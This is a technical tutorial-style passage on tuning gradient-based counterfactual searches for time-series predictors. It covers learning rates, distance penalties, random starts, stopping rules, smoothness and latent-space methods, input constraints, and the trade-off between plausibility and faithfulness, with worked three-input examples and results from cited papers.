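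To find how much each input affects the forecast, the user can restore one input at a time to its recorded value and run the predictor again. In Adam's solution, which changes all three inputs equally, restoring the oldest input lowers the forecast by 0.375, the middle one by 0.75 and the newest by 1.5. The effect therefore halves with each step back in time, which can't be seen from the equal changes alone.

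### Learning rate and step limit

With gradient descent on the squared error, every update multiplies the gap between forecast and target by

$$1 - 2\eta\,\|g\|^2 = 1 - 2.625\,\eta$$

where $\|g\|^2 = 0.25^2 + 0.5^2 + 1^2 = 1.3125$. A rate of about 0.38 closes the gap in one update. Above about 0.76 the factor is below $-1$, so the forecast jumps over the target and lands further away each time. At a rate of 0.8 it goes from 3 to 8.51, then to 2.45, then to 9.12. The symptom is a forecast that alternates between the two sides of the target with growing swings.

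For the squared error, the upper limit on gradient descent's learning rate $\eta$ is $1/\|g\|^2$, where $g$ is the gradient of the forecast with respect to the past inputs. If every input had twice the effect on the forecast, the limit would fall to a quarter. In a network, $g$ also depends on the history, so a rate that works for one shop's sales may cause divergence on another's. Adam's steps stay near $\eta$ whatever the gradient's size, so too high a rate usually makes the forecast oscillate around the target rather than diverge.

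A learning rate that is too low is harder to notice. At a rate of 0.001 with 100 updates, gradient descent raises the forecast only from 3 to about 3.61, and Adam raises it to about 3.17. Neither search finds a valid history, although the table above lists three. The loss is still falling when both searches stop, whereas it would have levelled off if they could make no further progress.

Adam's progress is easy to estimate in advance. With $K$ updates it can move each input by roughly $\eta K$, so the forecast can change by roughly

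$$\eta K \sum_i |g_i|$$

Here that is $0.001 \times 100 \times 1.75 = 0.175$, well below the 2.625 required. At that rate Adam would need at least 1,500 updates. For a network, the user can compute the same estimate from the gradients at the recorded history, but it becomes less accurate as the optimised history moves away from the recorded one.

The same arithmetic gives a cap of about 0.1 per input under ForecastCF's settings. Wang and colleagues do not state this cap, and their results show that it is only approximate. If each of $d$ inputs moves by at most 0.1, the straight-line distance from the recorded history is at most $0.1\sqrt{d}$. This limit is 0.84 for their cash-machine data, which has 70 inputs, but the average distance for one network was 0.912. Three of their 24 combinations of dataset and network exceed the limit. Adam can take steps larger than $\eta$ when gradients grow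 during the search, because its running average of the gradient responds faster than its running average of the squared gradient.

Wang and colleagues also tested how ForecastCF responds to different targets, using a set of banking series. They varied the requested change between $-50$ and $+50$ per cent, and the width setting $fr$ between 0.25 and 5. Requests near zero and wide bands gave the highest validity and the smallest edits. This pattern is expected from any method, since such targets are easier, but a cap on movement would also produce it, because larger requests need larger edits. Varying the target and the step limit together could separate the two explanations.

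An experiment on hypergraphs, rather than sequences, shows how many of a search's failures can be due to these settings. *Counterfactual Explanations for Hypergraph Neural Networks* (Veglianti, Antonelli and Tolomei, 2026) studies networks that label the nodes of a hypergraph, a graph in which one link can join many nodes. The search removes a node from some of its links until its label changes. On a co-authorship dataset, it succeeded for 9.8 per cent of nodes with a learning rate of 1 and 200 updates, and for 62.6 per cent with a rate of 100 and 600 updates. Someone who had run only the first version might have concluded that removing links rarely changes a label.

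The average number of removals also rose, from 0.12 to 0.91. These averages are below one, so they evidently include the failed searches, and much of the rise probably comes from more searches succeeding. The variant that deletes whole links improved from 8.8 to 53.8 per cent.

A learning rate does not carry over from one set-up to another. Veglianti and colleagues use plain gradient descent on numbers that pass through a sigmoid, which is one reason their rates can be so large. In *Counterfactual Training*, Altmeyer and colleagues also use plain gradient descent by default, with a rate of 0.25 and at most 30 updates. Neither paper's rates are a guide to a good rate for Adam on a scaled sales history.

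### The weight on distance

A penalty on distance prevents the forecast from reaching an exact target. Suppose the loss is the squared error plus $w$ times the squared distance from the recorded history. At the minimum, the pull towards the target balances the pull back, and solving for the change in the history gives

$$x' - x = \frac{2.625\,g}{w + 1.3125}$$

The remaining gap between the forecast and the target is $2.625\,w/(w + 1.3125)$, which is positive for every $w > 0$. The forecast stops at 4.49 with $w = 1$, at 5.44 with $w = 0.1$ and at 5.61 with $w = 0.01$. The symptom of this problem is that the loss curve is flat and the search has clearly settled, but the forecast still lies between the original forecast and the target.

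A band solves the problem if the penalty is weak enough. For the band from 5 to 6.25, any $w$ up to about 0.41 gives a valid history. Nobody knows this limit in advance for a network, so the usual remedy, as in the 2017 method, is to raise the weight on the target until the search succeeds. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, start with a weight of 1 on the target, run 1,000 updates, and double the weight if the prediction has not flipped. For DiCE, whose weight multiplies the distance instead, they start at 10 and divide by 10.

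In the three-input example, the forecast is 4.49 with a target weight of 1, 4.90 with a weight of 2 and 5.2 with a weight of 4, so the procedure stops after two doublings. This slightly overshoots the target of 5, and the resulting history is 1.92 from the original, whereas the nearest history with a forecast of 5 is 1.75 away. A few more runs with weights between 2 and 4 would remove most of the extra distance.

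Veglianti and colleagues make the same choice separately for each node, taking the largest distance weight that still changes the label. Compared with a fixed weight of 0.1, this raised the success rate on six of ten datasets and left it unchanged on three. On the tenth, the rate fell from 54 to 24 per cent, which is odd, because trying several weights should work at least as well as using one of them. The search also took 5 to 26 times as long. A fixed weight of 0.5 found nothing on the tenth dataset, so a weight that suits most cases can still fail on an entire dataset.

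A squared distance penalty also reduces the influence of the optimiser. With this penalty, the loss in the example has a single minimum, which both gradient descent and Adam reach if they run long enough. For small $w$, that minimum is close to $(4.5,\ 3,\ 3)$. Adam first changes all three inputs by nearly equal amounts to bring the forecast towards the target, then slowly redistributes the changes while the forecast hardly moves. If the search stops as soon as the forecast is valid, it returns the nearly equal changes, and the penalty has had little effect.

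With an absolute distance penalty, the search can remain at the recorded history. The absolute value has a kink at zero, so even the smallest edit raises the penalty by $w$ per unit of change. In the example, the squared error initially falls by 5.25 per unit of change in the newest input and by less for the others. If $w$ is above 5.25, any small edit raises the penalty more than it lowers the error, so the recorded history is the minimum.

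This may have happened in some of Slack and colleagues' searches, which use absolute distances. With Adam at a learning rate of 0.01, the search sometimes stayed at its starting point, mostly with the objective of Wachter and colleagues. When Slack and colleagues switched to gradient descent with momentum, which adds a fraction of each step to the next, the search moved away from the starting point at the same learning rate. They do not give a cause, and a kink alone would not explain why the search moved with one optimiser and not the other. Logging the target loss and the penalty separately helps to detect a kink, because the target loss then has a clear gradient at the start while the history stays still.

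Altmeyer and colleagues also report that the strength of a penalty matters a great deal, but their penalty limits the size of a network's scores while they train it as a classifier on counterfactuals. When the penalty is too weak, gradients can explode. They use tables and images, not sequences, and judge each setting by the classifier it produces. Using their values as distance weights in a search on a fixed predictor would be a mistake.

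### Starting points and seeds

If the search starts from the recorded history and the predictor has no random parts, repeating the search gives the same answer. The random seed matters when the starting point is random or when dropout is left on. Dropout is a training method that switches off random units, so each gradient is slightly different. The seed also matters when the predictor is retrained, but then the model being explained has changed too. Wang and colleagues report averages over five runs without their spread, while Voets and colleagues, in later tests, report how ForecastCF's results vary across seeds.

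In the three-input example, gradient descent without a distance term moves only along $g$, so it corrects the part of a random start's noise that affects the forecast and leaves the rest. If the start sets the oldest input 1 too high, the final changes are $(1.45,\ 0.90,\ 1.81)$ instead of $(0.5,\ 1,\ 2)$. About 95 per cent of the error in the oldest input remains, compared with 24 per cent for an equal error in the newest input. The most noise therefore remains in the inputs to which the predictor is least sensitive, and a plot of the result would show a large edit there.

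A distance term removes this noise in a linear model, but in a network, different starts may still lead to different local minima. In *Endogenous Macrodynamics in Algorithmic Recourse*, Altmeyer, Dobiczek and colleagues (2023) mention repeated runs from random starts as a simple way to get a varied set of counterfactuals. A single run returns only one of these counterfactuals, with no indication that others exist.

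Slack and colleagues tested how far this dependence could go by training networks to exploit it. In their scenario, a lender wants to pass a fairness audit while secretly making it easier for one group to get a loan. The auditor runs a counterfactual search from each rejected applicant's data and compares how much the data must change for members of each group to be approved. The lender adds a small fixed vector $\delta$ to the favoured applicants' data before running the same search.

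Slack and colleagues trained such a network in two stages. In the first, they trained the weights and $\delta$ together so that the network classified accurately, $\delta$ stayed small, and adding $\delta$ to a rejected applicant's data produced an acceptance. In the second, they fixed $\delta$ and adjusted the weights further so that searches from the unaltered data would end equally far away for both groups, while searches from $x + \delta$ would end close to $x$.

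The experiments covered four search methods and two tabular datasets, one on violent crime in US communities and one on German credit applicants. The largest effect was on the crime data with the objective of Wachter and colleagues. For the favoured group, searches that started from the recorded data ended at an average distance of 35.31 from it, while those that started from $x + \delta$ ended at 1.76. The changes in $\delta$ added up to only 0.80 standard deviations across 99 features. Accuracy was 80.9 per cent, compared with 81.2 for an ordinary network. Across all eight combinations of method and dataset, this shift in starting point reduced the distance by a factor of 1.8 to 20.1.

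A small change of starting point can produce a very different counterfactual, but these results do not show that it usually does. When Slack and colleagues ran the same comparison on ordinary networks, the shift changed the average distance by about 15 per cent or less in seven of eight cases and reduced it by 32 per cent in the eighth. The twentyfold effect required a network built to produce it, so it matters most to someone explaining a predictor supplied by a party with an interest in the answer.

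The attack was weaker on the credit data, which Slack and colleagues attribute to the search using fewer features, 7 instead of 99. Long histories also have many inputs, so a sequence model might be just as easy to manipulate, but these experiments did not test one.

Adding random noise to the starting point was the most effective defence tested. With noise of one standard deviation, the reduction for the crime data was 1.2 times, compared with 16.9 times when the search started at the average of the positively classified cases. The manipulated network in the noise test was also less accurate, at 75.3 per cent against 81.4. A manipulator who must shape the loss around many possible starting points evidently has to give up some accuracy.

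### Stopping rules

The search commonly ends either after a fixed number of updates or when the output meets the target. Altmeyer and colleagues prefer stopping at the target for their classifiers because it defines success by the model's output. With a fixed number of updates, two histories may differ only because one search had more updates left after reaching the target.

If the search stops at the first valid output, the learning rate also affects which history it finds. In the earlier example with the band from 5 to 6.25, gradient descent at a rate of 0.05 stopped at a history 1.79 from the original. At a rate of 0.19, it jumps almost to the middle of the band in one update and stops at a distance of 2.29, which is 28 per cent further away. A user who compares edit sizes across products should therefore use the same rate for all of them, or continue each search until it finds the edge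 of the band.

Small steps tend to leave the forecast close to the band's nearer bound. That suits a user who wants the smallest edit, but rounding the altered history to whole units can then push the forecast out of the band. A sign of this risk is that the results all lie just inside the nearer bound. Searching with a slightly narrower band and doing the final check against the original one leaves some margin.

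For a classifier, the corresponding choice is the probability at which the search stops. Suppose the sigmoid's input is $-2$. Raising it by 2 gives a probability of 0.5, which is just enough to change the decision. Reaching 0.95, where the model strongly favours the other class, requires a rise of 4.94. In a linear model, the history found at 0.95 is therefore about two and a half times as far from the original as the one found at 0.5.

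When tuning on four synthetic datasets, Altmeyer and colleagues tried several thresholds. A threshold of 0.5 generally gave the best results because more searches reached it. On harder data, even genuine examples may not reach a high threshold. In their main experiments, they used 0.5 for seven of the nine datasets, 0.75 for one and 0.9 for another. Allowing more updates also generally helped because more searches finished. Both findings depend on their purpose, which was to obtain many completed counterfactuals for training. Someone explaining a single medical alarm might reasonably accept more failures to use a stricter threshold.

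### Flat losses

When a classifier is very confident, or a forecaster's hidden units are near their limits, the loss is almost flat around the recorded history, so plain gradient descent barely changes the inputs. The gradient is tiny for every input, even the most recent, from the first update. This distinguishes the problem from ordinary forgetting, which shrinks the gradients for old inputs but leaves those for recent inputs large.

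Adam largely compensates for a flat loss, because it rescales a gradient of 0.0001 to about the same step as a gradient of 1. It stops compensating when the gradient is smaller than $\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 10^{-7}$ and a gradient of $10^{-8}$, the first step is only about a tenth of the usual size. In 32-bit arithmetic the gradient can also become exactly zero. If a sigmoid's input is above about 17, the computer rounds the probability to 1 and its derivative to 0. Changing the learning rate then has no effect, but a loss computed on the sigmoid's input still has a gradient.

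Veglianti and colleagues deal with flat losses by setting the learning rate from the gradient itself:

$$\eta = \frac{(\tau + \log C)/K}{\|\nabla\|^2 + \varepsilon}$$

Here $C$ is the number of classes, $K$ is the number of updates left, $\tau = 0.1$ is a margin, and $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. The symbol $\nabla$ stands for the gradient of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability of the original class. A small step along the gradient raises $-\log p$ by about $\eta\|\nabla\|^2$, so the rule is meant to raise $-\log p$ in equal steps from near zero to just above $\log C$. At that point $p$ is below $1/C$, so the original class can no longer be the most likely.

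Under this rule, a smaller gradient gives a larger learning rate, and a large step may overshoot the nearest solution. For the variant that deletes whole links, computing the rate once at the start changed the label for 89 per cent of nodes in the co-authorship data, with 2.33 deletions on average. Recomputing it at updates 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on changed the label for 80 per cent, with 1.49 deletions on average. The rate fell during the search when Veglianti and colleagues recomputed it, which suggests that the initial rate was too high for later updates. Users of this rule should check whether a smaller edit also works before interpreting the size of the one they found.

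### A procedure for checking the settings

The following checks require only repeated runs of the search. On the banking series, Wang and colleagues' times come to about one second per history for a GRU, a recurrent network similar to an LSTM, and about 20 seconds for WaveNet, a convolutional network. Twenty extra runs per history would take about 20 seconds for the GRU and seven minutes for WaveNet.

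1. Before searching, record the forecast and the input gradient at the recorded history. For Adam, compare $\eta K \sum_i |g_i|$ with the change the target requires, and raise the step limit if it falls short.
2. During the search, log the target loss, the distance penalty, the largest edit to any input and the size of the gradient at every update. Record whether the search met the target or ran out of steps.
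3. If it failed, allow ten times as many updates, then try a higher learning rate and a larger weight on the target. Treat a failure as evidence about the predictor only if it survives all three changes.
4. If it succeeded, repeat it with half the learning rate and twice the step limit, then with a different optimiser, then with absolute instead of squared distance. Record which inputs change in every run and in which direction.
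5. Start ten runs from copies of the history with small random changes, no larger than normal measurement error, and save the seeds. Measure every result from the recorded history, not from its own starting point.
6. For each candidate, restore one edited input at a time and record how far the forecast moves back. Restore neighbouring inputs together as well, because a network may respond only to their combination.

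An explanation is suspect if the direction of an important edit depends on the optimiser, if small changes to the starting point produce very different histories, or if undoing the largest edits barely changes the prediction. In these cases it is better to report several histories than to choose one. Agreement between runs is limited evidence, since the runs may share a bias. For example, all three methods in the table raise the newest input by at least 1.5, but raising only the oldest input to 14.5 meets the target just as well.

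## Keeping the alternative history realistic and changeable

With any optimiser, an altered history can meet the target and still be one that no patient or shop could produce, because neither the target loss nor the distance penalty depends on which histories occur in practice.

Suppose a pulse trace has 100 samples. Raising one sample by 1 creates a sharp spike, while raising all 100 by 0.1 slightly lifts the baseline. Both altered traces are a straight-line distance of 1 from the original, but by total absolute change the spike is ten times closer. If the predictor reacts strongly to that one sample, the search will return the spike, even though no heart produces one. Ceylan and colleagues describe this problem in signals from wearable devices. They add that distance can also exaggerate a change, because a small shift in time preserves the shape of every beat but produces a large distance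 when the traces are compared sample by sample.

*Plausibility* is how closely an altered history resembles real data. A search can improve it by penalising abrupt changes or by drawing candidates from a second network that has learnt what real data look like. A plausible history may still alter inputs that nobody could have changed.

### Smoothness penalties

Sulem and colleagues add a penalty on the jumps between neighbouring values. For a single series and an altered stretch of $S$ time steps, it is

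$$L_{\text{smooth}} = \frac{\lambda_T}{S-1}\sum_{t=1}^{S-1}\big|x'_{t+1}-x'_t\big|$$

where $\lambda_T$ sets its weight. In a flat trace, the spike of height 1 adds 2 to the sum, one unit on the way up and one on the way down. Raising the whole baseline adds nothing.

However, the sum treats a sudden step and a gradual climb alike. A rise from 0 to 1 adds 1 to the sum whether it happens in a single jump or in ten steps of 0.1. Squaring the jumps would give 1 for the single jump and 0.1 for the ten steps. Kinjo instead measures changes in slope, with terms of the form $|(x'_{t+2}-x'_{t+1})-(x'_{t+1}-x'_t)|$, which are zero for a steady climb and add up to 2 for the sudden step. Kinjo uses this measure to compare finished results, on the grounds that firms can seldom change prices or budgets suddenly.

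Ceylan and colleagues minimise the 95th percentile of the absolute jumps. On its own, this measure would miss the spike in the pulse trace, which causes only two large jumps out of 99. Their search also keeps several features of the waveform, including its steepest slope, close to their original values.

Sulem and colleagues' penalty relies on normal data being smoother than anomalous data. This holds for a spike in web traffic, but not for a stuck sensor, which produces a perfectly flat line, or for a healthy electrocardiogram, which has a sharp peak in every beat that the penalty would flatten. The penalty is also summed over only the altered stretch, so it does not penalise a jump from the last unaltered value to the first altered one.

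A second version of their method restricts the search to blurring the series. Each altered value is a weighted average of the values around it, and the search sets the width of that average at each time step. An average cannot exceed the largest value that goes into it, so this version never adds a peak higher than those on record, but it also cannot find a counterfactual that needs one.

### Examples from along the search path

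For a spike, closeness and plausibility conflict. The nearest version that the detector no longer flags has a slightly lower spike, whereas normal behaviour has no spike. Sulem and colleagues therefore keep several unflagged versions from along the search path instead of one. In their plots of performance data from internet companies, the sets from free edits covered a wide range of spike heights, so a reader could see how the anomaly score changed with height. The sets from blurring varied less and stayed relatively close to the record.

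They also tried a method without gradients. A separate forecasting model generates many possible continuations of the data before the anomaly, and the method keeps those that the detector does not flag. The forecasting model isn't given the anomalous stretch, so its samples aren't constrained to stay close to the recorded data. The averages below come from the same performance data and a convolutional detector. The distances allow for small shifts in timing, and roughness is the sum of absolute jumps.

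| Method | Distance from the record | Distance from the median continuation | Roughness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free edits with smoothness penalty | 3.08 | 15.31 | 31.67 |
| Blurring | 5.94 | 2.16 | 3.21 |
| Sampled continuations | 32.05 | 0.21 | 2.42 |

Sulem and colleagues acknowledge that the middle column favours the sampled continuations, because it compares them with their own median. The last column has no such bias, and free edits score worst on it even though their loss penalises exactly this quantity. A few extreme cases may account for much of their average score, since its standard deviation is 207. Sulem and colleagues write that sampled continuations are generally rougher than gradient-based results, and their figures support this for the Yahoo series. For the internet companies' data, however, the sampled continuations are the smoothest with both detectors.

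When a system has dozens of sensors, a counterfactual that changes all of them is hard to read. The sparse version of the method gives each channel $i$ a selector $s_i$ between 0 and 1. It builds the altered channel as $s_i z_i + (1-s_i)x_i$, where $x_i$ is the recorded channel and $z_i$ is a freely edited copy. A penalty on the selectors pushes most of them towards zero, which leaves those channels as recorded.

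On server data with 38 channels, the sparse version with free edits cut the share of anomalies without any counterfactual from 42.9 to 20 per cent for one detector. On satellite data, that share rose from 5.6 to 23.6 per cent for the same detector. Sulem and colleagues also had labels showing which channels in the server data were truly anomalous. In the most precise case, 68 per cent of the channels that the search changed were truly anomalous, but it changed only 7 per cent of all the anomalous channels. An engineer could reasonably start with the channels the search changed, but could not rule out the rest.

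### Local weights

Glacier, a method for classifiers that Wang, Samsten and colleagues published in 2024, penalises changes to some parts of a series and leaves others free. Its loss has the form

$$w\,L_{\text{pred}} + (1-w)\sum_t c_t\, d(x'_t, x_t)$$

where $L_{\text{pred}}$ measures how far the classifier is from the target and $c_t$ is the weight on changes at time $t$. tscf-eval's *Source code for tscf_eval.counterfactuals.glacier*, an independent implementation, sets the local weights as follows.

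1. Divide the series into segments, 11 by default, at points where its pattern changes.
2. Make 100 copies, and in each replace a random selection of segments with a background signal built from the series' steadiest frequency.
3. Run the classifier on every copy, and fit a linear model that estimates how much each segment raises the probability of the original class.
4. Give weight 0 to the quarter of segments with the lowest estimates, and weight 1 to the others.

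With 11 segments, three are usually free to change. The ranking accounts for sign, so a segment that already favours another class has a low estimate and is free to change.

These weights can determine where the edits go. In the three-input example, suppose the oldest input has weight 0 and the other two have weight 1. The loss then has a single minimum, where the oldest input rises from 4 to 14.5 and the others stay the same, which meets the target without any penalty. A reader who did not know the weights might conclude that the predictor relies mainly on the oldest input, although that input has the smallest effect on the forecast. An input with zero weight therefore needs a limit on how far it may move.

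### Searching in a latent space

Glacier can also search through an autoencoder, which is a pair of networks trained together on real series. The encoder compresses a series into a short list of numbers $z$, its latent code, and the decoder $D$ turns the code back into a series. The search changes the code instead of the series:

$$x' = D(z), \qquad z \leftarrow z - \eta\left(\frac{\partial D}{\partial z}\right)^{\!\top}\frac{\partial L}{\partial x'}$$

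The last factor is the same input gradient as before, which backpropagation now also carries through the decoder. Every candidate is therefore an output of the decoder. A decoder trained only on ordinary heartbeats will have difficulty producing an isolated spike, although codes far from those used in training may still decode to nonsense.

For example, suppose every history in the training data has the shape of $(4, 2, 1)$ at some scale, so that the decoder is simply $D(z) = z \times (4, 2, 1)$. The recorded history has the code $z = 1$, and the forecast is $3z$, so reaching the target of 5.625 requires $z = 1.875$.

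| Search | Change in $x_1$, $x_2$, $x_3$ | Altered history | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the inputs | 0.5, 1, 2 | (4.5, 3, 3) | 2.29 |
| On the latent code | 3.5, 1.75, 0.875 | (7.5, 3.75, 1.875) | 4.01 |

Both histories give exactly the target forecast. Only the second resembles the training data, but it changes the oldest input most, even though the predictor is least sensitive to that input. The decoder determines the order of the edits.

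Decoders also reproduce series imperfectly. If this one returned $(4, 2, 1.3)$ for the recorded history, the forecast would already be 3.3 before the search changed anything. Comparing the search's result with both the record and the decoder's copy of it separates the search's edits from the decoder's error.

### Generators that learn the classes

*GenFacts* (Seifi, Ibrahimi and colleagues, 2025) takes the classifier's labels into account when training its generator, a variational autoencoder. Training keeps the codes of real data close to a standard normal distribution, so codes near zero should decode to typical series. One added loss penalises differences between the frozen classifier's class probabilities for a series and for its reconstruction. Another draws codes from the same class together and pushes codes from different classes apart.

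With both networks frozen, the search minimises

$$-\log P\big(y^+ \mid D(z)\big) + 0.5\,\big\|D(z)-x\big\|^2 + 0.001\,\|z\|^2$$

where $y^+$ is the target class. The last term keeps the code near the typical region. The search starts from the average code of several nearby examples of the target class. Seifi and colleagues found that this gave faster and more frequent success than starting from the code of the original series.

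GenFacts was tested on radar recordings of five hand gestures. An altered gesture counted as plausible if outlier detectors accepted it and its distances from training examples were within the normal range, both judged on summary features of the gesture. GenFacts scored 87.5 per cent. The 18.7 per cent improvement the paper reports is its lead in percentage points over CoMTE, a method that copies stretches from real examples of the target class. The strongest competitor, Multi-SpaCE, scored 71.9 per cent, 15.6 points below GenFacts, but stayed much closer to the original gestures, at an average distance of 28.8 against 97.5 for GenFacts. Both methods always reached the target class.

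In the human study, five people looked at altered versions of ambiguous diagonal swipes. They marked a version as interpretable if it clearly corrected the gesture and showed how to adjust the movement. GenFacts scored 90.4 per cent, CoMTE 38.6 and Multi-SpaCE 5.5. Most of Multi-SpaCE's gestures passed the outlier test but hardly any helped the evaluators, which suggests that the automatic plausibility score is a poor substitute for human judgement. The evaluators judged only how useful the gestures were as instructions, not whether the changes reflected what the classifier had learnt.

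One of the paper's tests raises doubts about that point. When Seifi and colleagues removed the term that pushes the search towards the target class, the search no longer used any gradient from the classifier, yet 81.3 per cent of the results still reached that class. The starting point and the generator were enough in most cases, although the classifier had influenced the generator during training.

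### Limits on which inputs may change

The search can enforce some restrictions without a second network. For example, sales cannot be negative, the calendar is fixed, and a shop can change its advertising but not the weather. To freeze an input, the search multiplies that input's gradient by zero at every update. To keep an input within a range, it moves any value outside the range to the nearest limit after each update.

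Freezing some inputs means the others must change more. If $g_{\text{free}}$ contains the gradients of the inputs that may still change, closing the gap of 2.625 in the three-input example requires a straight-line distance of at least $2.625/\|g_{\text{free}}\|$.

| Inputs free to change | Change in $x_1$, $x_2$, $x_3$ | Altered history | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.5, 1, 2 | (4.5, 3, 3) | 2.29 |
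| $x_2$ and $x_3$ | 0, 1.05, 2.1 | (4, 3.05, 3.1) | 2.35 |
| $x_1$ and $x_2$ | 2.1, 4.2, 0 | (6.1, 6.2, 1) | 4.70 |
| $x_1$ only | 10.5, 0, 0 | (14.5, 2, 1) | 10.5 |

Freezing the oldest input barely increases the distance, while freezing the latest doubles it. If only the oldest input can change, it must rise by $2.625/0.25 = 10.5$. Comparing these distances shows how much the easiest change depends on each input.

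The freeze has to apply during the search. If the user searches without it, gets $(4.5, 3, 3)$ and then restores the latest input to 1, the forecast drops to 3.625. Limits can also make the target impossible to reach. If no value may exceed 6 and the latest input is frozen, the highest possible forecast is $1.5 + 3 + 1 = 5.5$, just below the target, so failure is the correct result of the search.

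Kinjo allows for inputs that are costly to change, though not impossible, by giving each variable and time step its own cost. With cost $c_i$ on the squared change to input $i$, the cheapest way to close the gap is

$$\Delta_i = 2.625\,\frac{g_i/c_i}{\sum_j g_j^2/c_j}$$

If the penalty for changing the latest input is four times that for changing each of the others, the changes become about $(1.17,\ 2.33,\ 1.17)$ instead of $(0.5,\ 1,\ 2)$. As the penalty on an input grows without limit, the change to that input shrinks to zero.

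Kinjo also runs separate optimisations in which only some variables may change. In the example of internet searches for sake, when only the searches for Japanese cuisine could change, they rose from the start of the window. When only those for hot pot could change, their rise was concentrated in the most recent months. When both could change, the late rise in hot pot was smaller. The size of an edit therefore depends on which other variables may change, so a report of the result should list all the permitted variables.

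Such limits are essential in glucose forecasting. A forecaster may receive past glucose readings alongside meals, insulin and exercise, and the easiest way to lower its forecast may be to lower the past readings, which no patient can do directly. COMET, which Voets and colleagues cite, applies constrained counterfactuals to multivariate glucose forecasts. Constraints can also create inconsistencies. If the search reduces breakfast but keeps the later readings fixed, the altered history still contains the glucose peak from the original meal. Kinjo's method avoids this by replacing recorded values with forecasts.

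Even a change that a patient could make may be poor advice. *Counterfactual Explanations with Domain Knowledge in Multivariate Time Series* (2024) alters only a patient's step counts to move predicted glucose from the prediabetic to the normal range. Each of its four examples changes five consecutive counts out of ten. The recorded counts total 858 steps. Two of the altered versions total 1,641 and 1,528, but the other two total only 743 and 679. A patient following the last would walk about a fifth less. The paper notes that its data lack food intake, which may be part of the reason. Limiting the search to step counts made the edits feasible, but it could not correct what the predictor had learnt about exercise.

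### The case against plausibility at all costs

A history can be plausible without being *faithful*, that is, without reflecting what the predictor has learnt. Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023) argue in *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals* that a generator learns what realistic data look like in the predictor's place, which can hide what the predictor has failed to learn.

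They illustrate this with a classifier of handwritten digits and an image of a nine. Three methods each alter the image until the classifier labels it a seven with high probability. The distance-based search of Wachter and colleagues returns an image that still looks like the original nine. A method that tries to reduce the classifier's uncertainty returns what looks like a nine with meaningless disturbances. Only a search in an autoencoder's latent space returns something like a real seven. All three images are valid, so the classifier's output cannot show which one best represents what the classifier has learnt.

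In the dissertation *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourse for Trustworthy AI*, Altmeyer (2026) calls "inducing plausibility at all costs" a "misguided paradigm for explainable AI". People may trust a faulty model because its explanations look sensible. Suppose a heart monitor's alarm stops whenever one sample in the trace jumps. An unconstrained search would probably find this fault, because a single jump is a small edit. A search through a decoder that produces only smooth heartbeats would return a healthy-looking trace instead, and the engineer would not discover the fault until a loose electrode caused a jump and silenced the alarm.

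Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues define the two properties in parallel. A counterfactual is plausible if it could have come from the true distribution of inputs in the target class, $p(x \mid y^+)$. It is faithful if it could have come from $p_\theta(x \mid y^+)$, the distribution implied by the model's own weights $\theta$. To sample from the second, they define the *energy* $\mathcal{E}_\theta(x \mid y^+)$ as minus the model's raw score for the target class, before conversion to a probability. Starting from a random input, they repeatedly move towards lower energy and add noise $r_j$:

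$$x_{j+1} = x_j - \frac{\epsilon^2}{2}\,\nabla_x \mathcal{E}_\theta(x_j \mid y^+) + \epsilon\, r_j$$

The average distance from a counterfactual to these samples measures its unfaithfulness, and the average distance to real examples from the target class measures its implausibility.

Their method, ECCCo, puts the energy into the search itself:

$$\min_{x'}\ \ell\big(f(x'), y^+\big) + \lambda_1\, d(x, x') + \lambda_2\, \mathcal{E}_\theta(x' \mid y^+) + \lambda_3\, \Omega(x')$$

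The first two terms are the usual target loss and distance. The last, $\Omega$, comes from conformal prediction, which uses held-out data to find the labels the model cannot reasonably exclude for a given input. This set tends to be larger for inputs unlike the training data, and $\Omega$ penalises large sets. The method uses no second network, so the result should look realistic only if the model has learnt what realistic inputs look like.

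The energy has its own weakness for ordinary classifiers, because it depends partly on the common level of the raw scores, which has no effect on the predictions. Scores of 2 and 0 for two classes give the first a probability of 0.88, and so do scores of 5 and 3, but the energies for that class are $-2$ and $-5$. Standard training evaluates only the probabilities, so it does not determine this level. Models trained to represent their inputs as well as to classify them do not leave it open in the same way. *Counterfactual Training*, by Altmeyer and colleagues, reports that ECCCo does well at producing plausible counterfactuals for such models and for ensembles of several networks.

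ECCCo is a method for classifiers, and a sales forecaster has no score for a target class. A forecaster that gives a probability distribution for each next value offers a natural counterpart, because it can also score the altered history:

$$-\sum_t \log p_\theta\big(x'_t \mid x'_1, \dots, x'_{t-1}\big)$$

A high total means that the altered history is unlikely according to the predictor itself. Sulem and colleagues measure plausibility with a similar score, but calculate it with a separate forecasting model. Using the predictor under study would make the score closer to a measure of faithfulness, in line with the reasoning behind ECCCo.

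*Counterfactual Training* instead changes the model until its faithful counterfactuals are also plausible. Altmeyer and colleagues report that this reduced implausibility by up to 90 per cent and, when some features could not change, lowered the average cost of a valid counterfactual by 19 per cent. The method helps someone still building a classifier, but it does not explain a predictor already in use. The same applies to models with causal counterfactuals built in, such as the one in *Self-Interpretable Time Series Prediction with Counterfactual Explanations* (2023).

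### When people will act on the result

The argument for faithfulness is strongest when an engineer wants to find out what is wrong with a predictor. Ceylan and colleagues describe doctors who instead want to know whether an attainable change, such as a lower heart rate or more regular breathing, would bring a patient's estimated risk below the treatment threshold. A spike that lowers the estimate faithfully reflects how the network behaves, but it does not help the doctor answer that question.

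Plausibility also affects how much we can trust the new forecast. If sales in the training data never exceeded 6, the history $(14.5, 2, 1)$ lies far outside that data. The formula in the three-input example still holds there, but a neural network's output would be unreliable. The altered history would still count as valid because the network's forecast hits the target, but a shop that achieved those sales might see a quite different result.

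*MetaPlate* (2026) searches for practical changes to a meal that would keep predicted glucose at or below 140 mg/dL after eating. It succeeded for 66 per cent of meals, compared with 54 per cent for the method of Wachter and colleagues and 50 per cent for DiCE. DiCE changed the fewest features of the meal, 1.8 on average. In this test, limiting the search to practical changes did not lower the success rate. These rates are based on the model's predictions, not on glucose measured after someone ate the altered meal.

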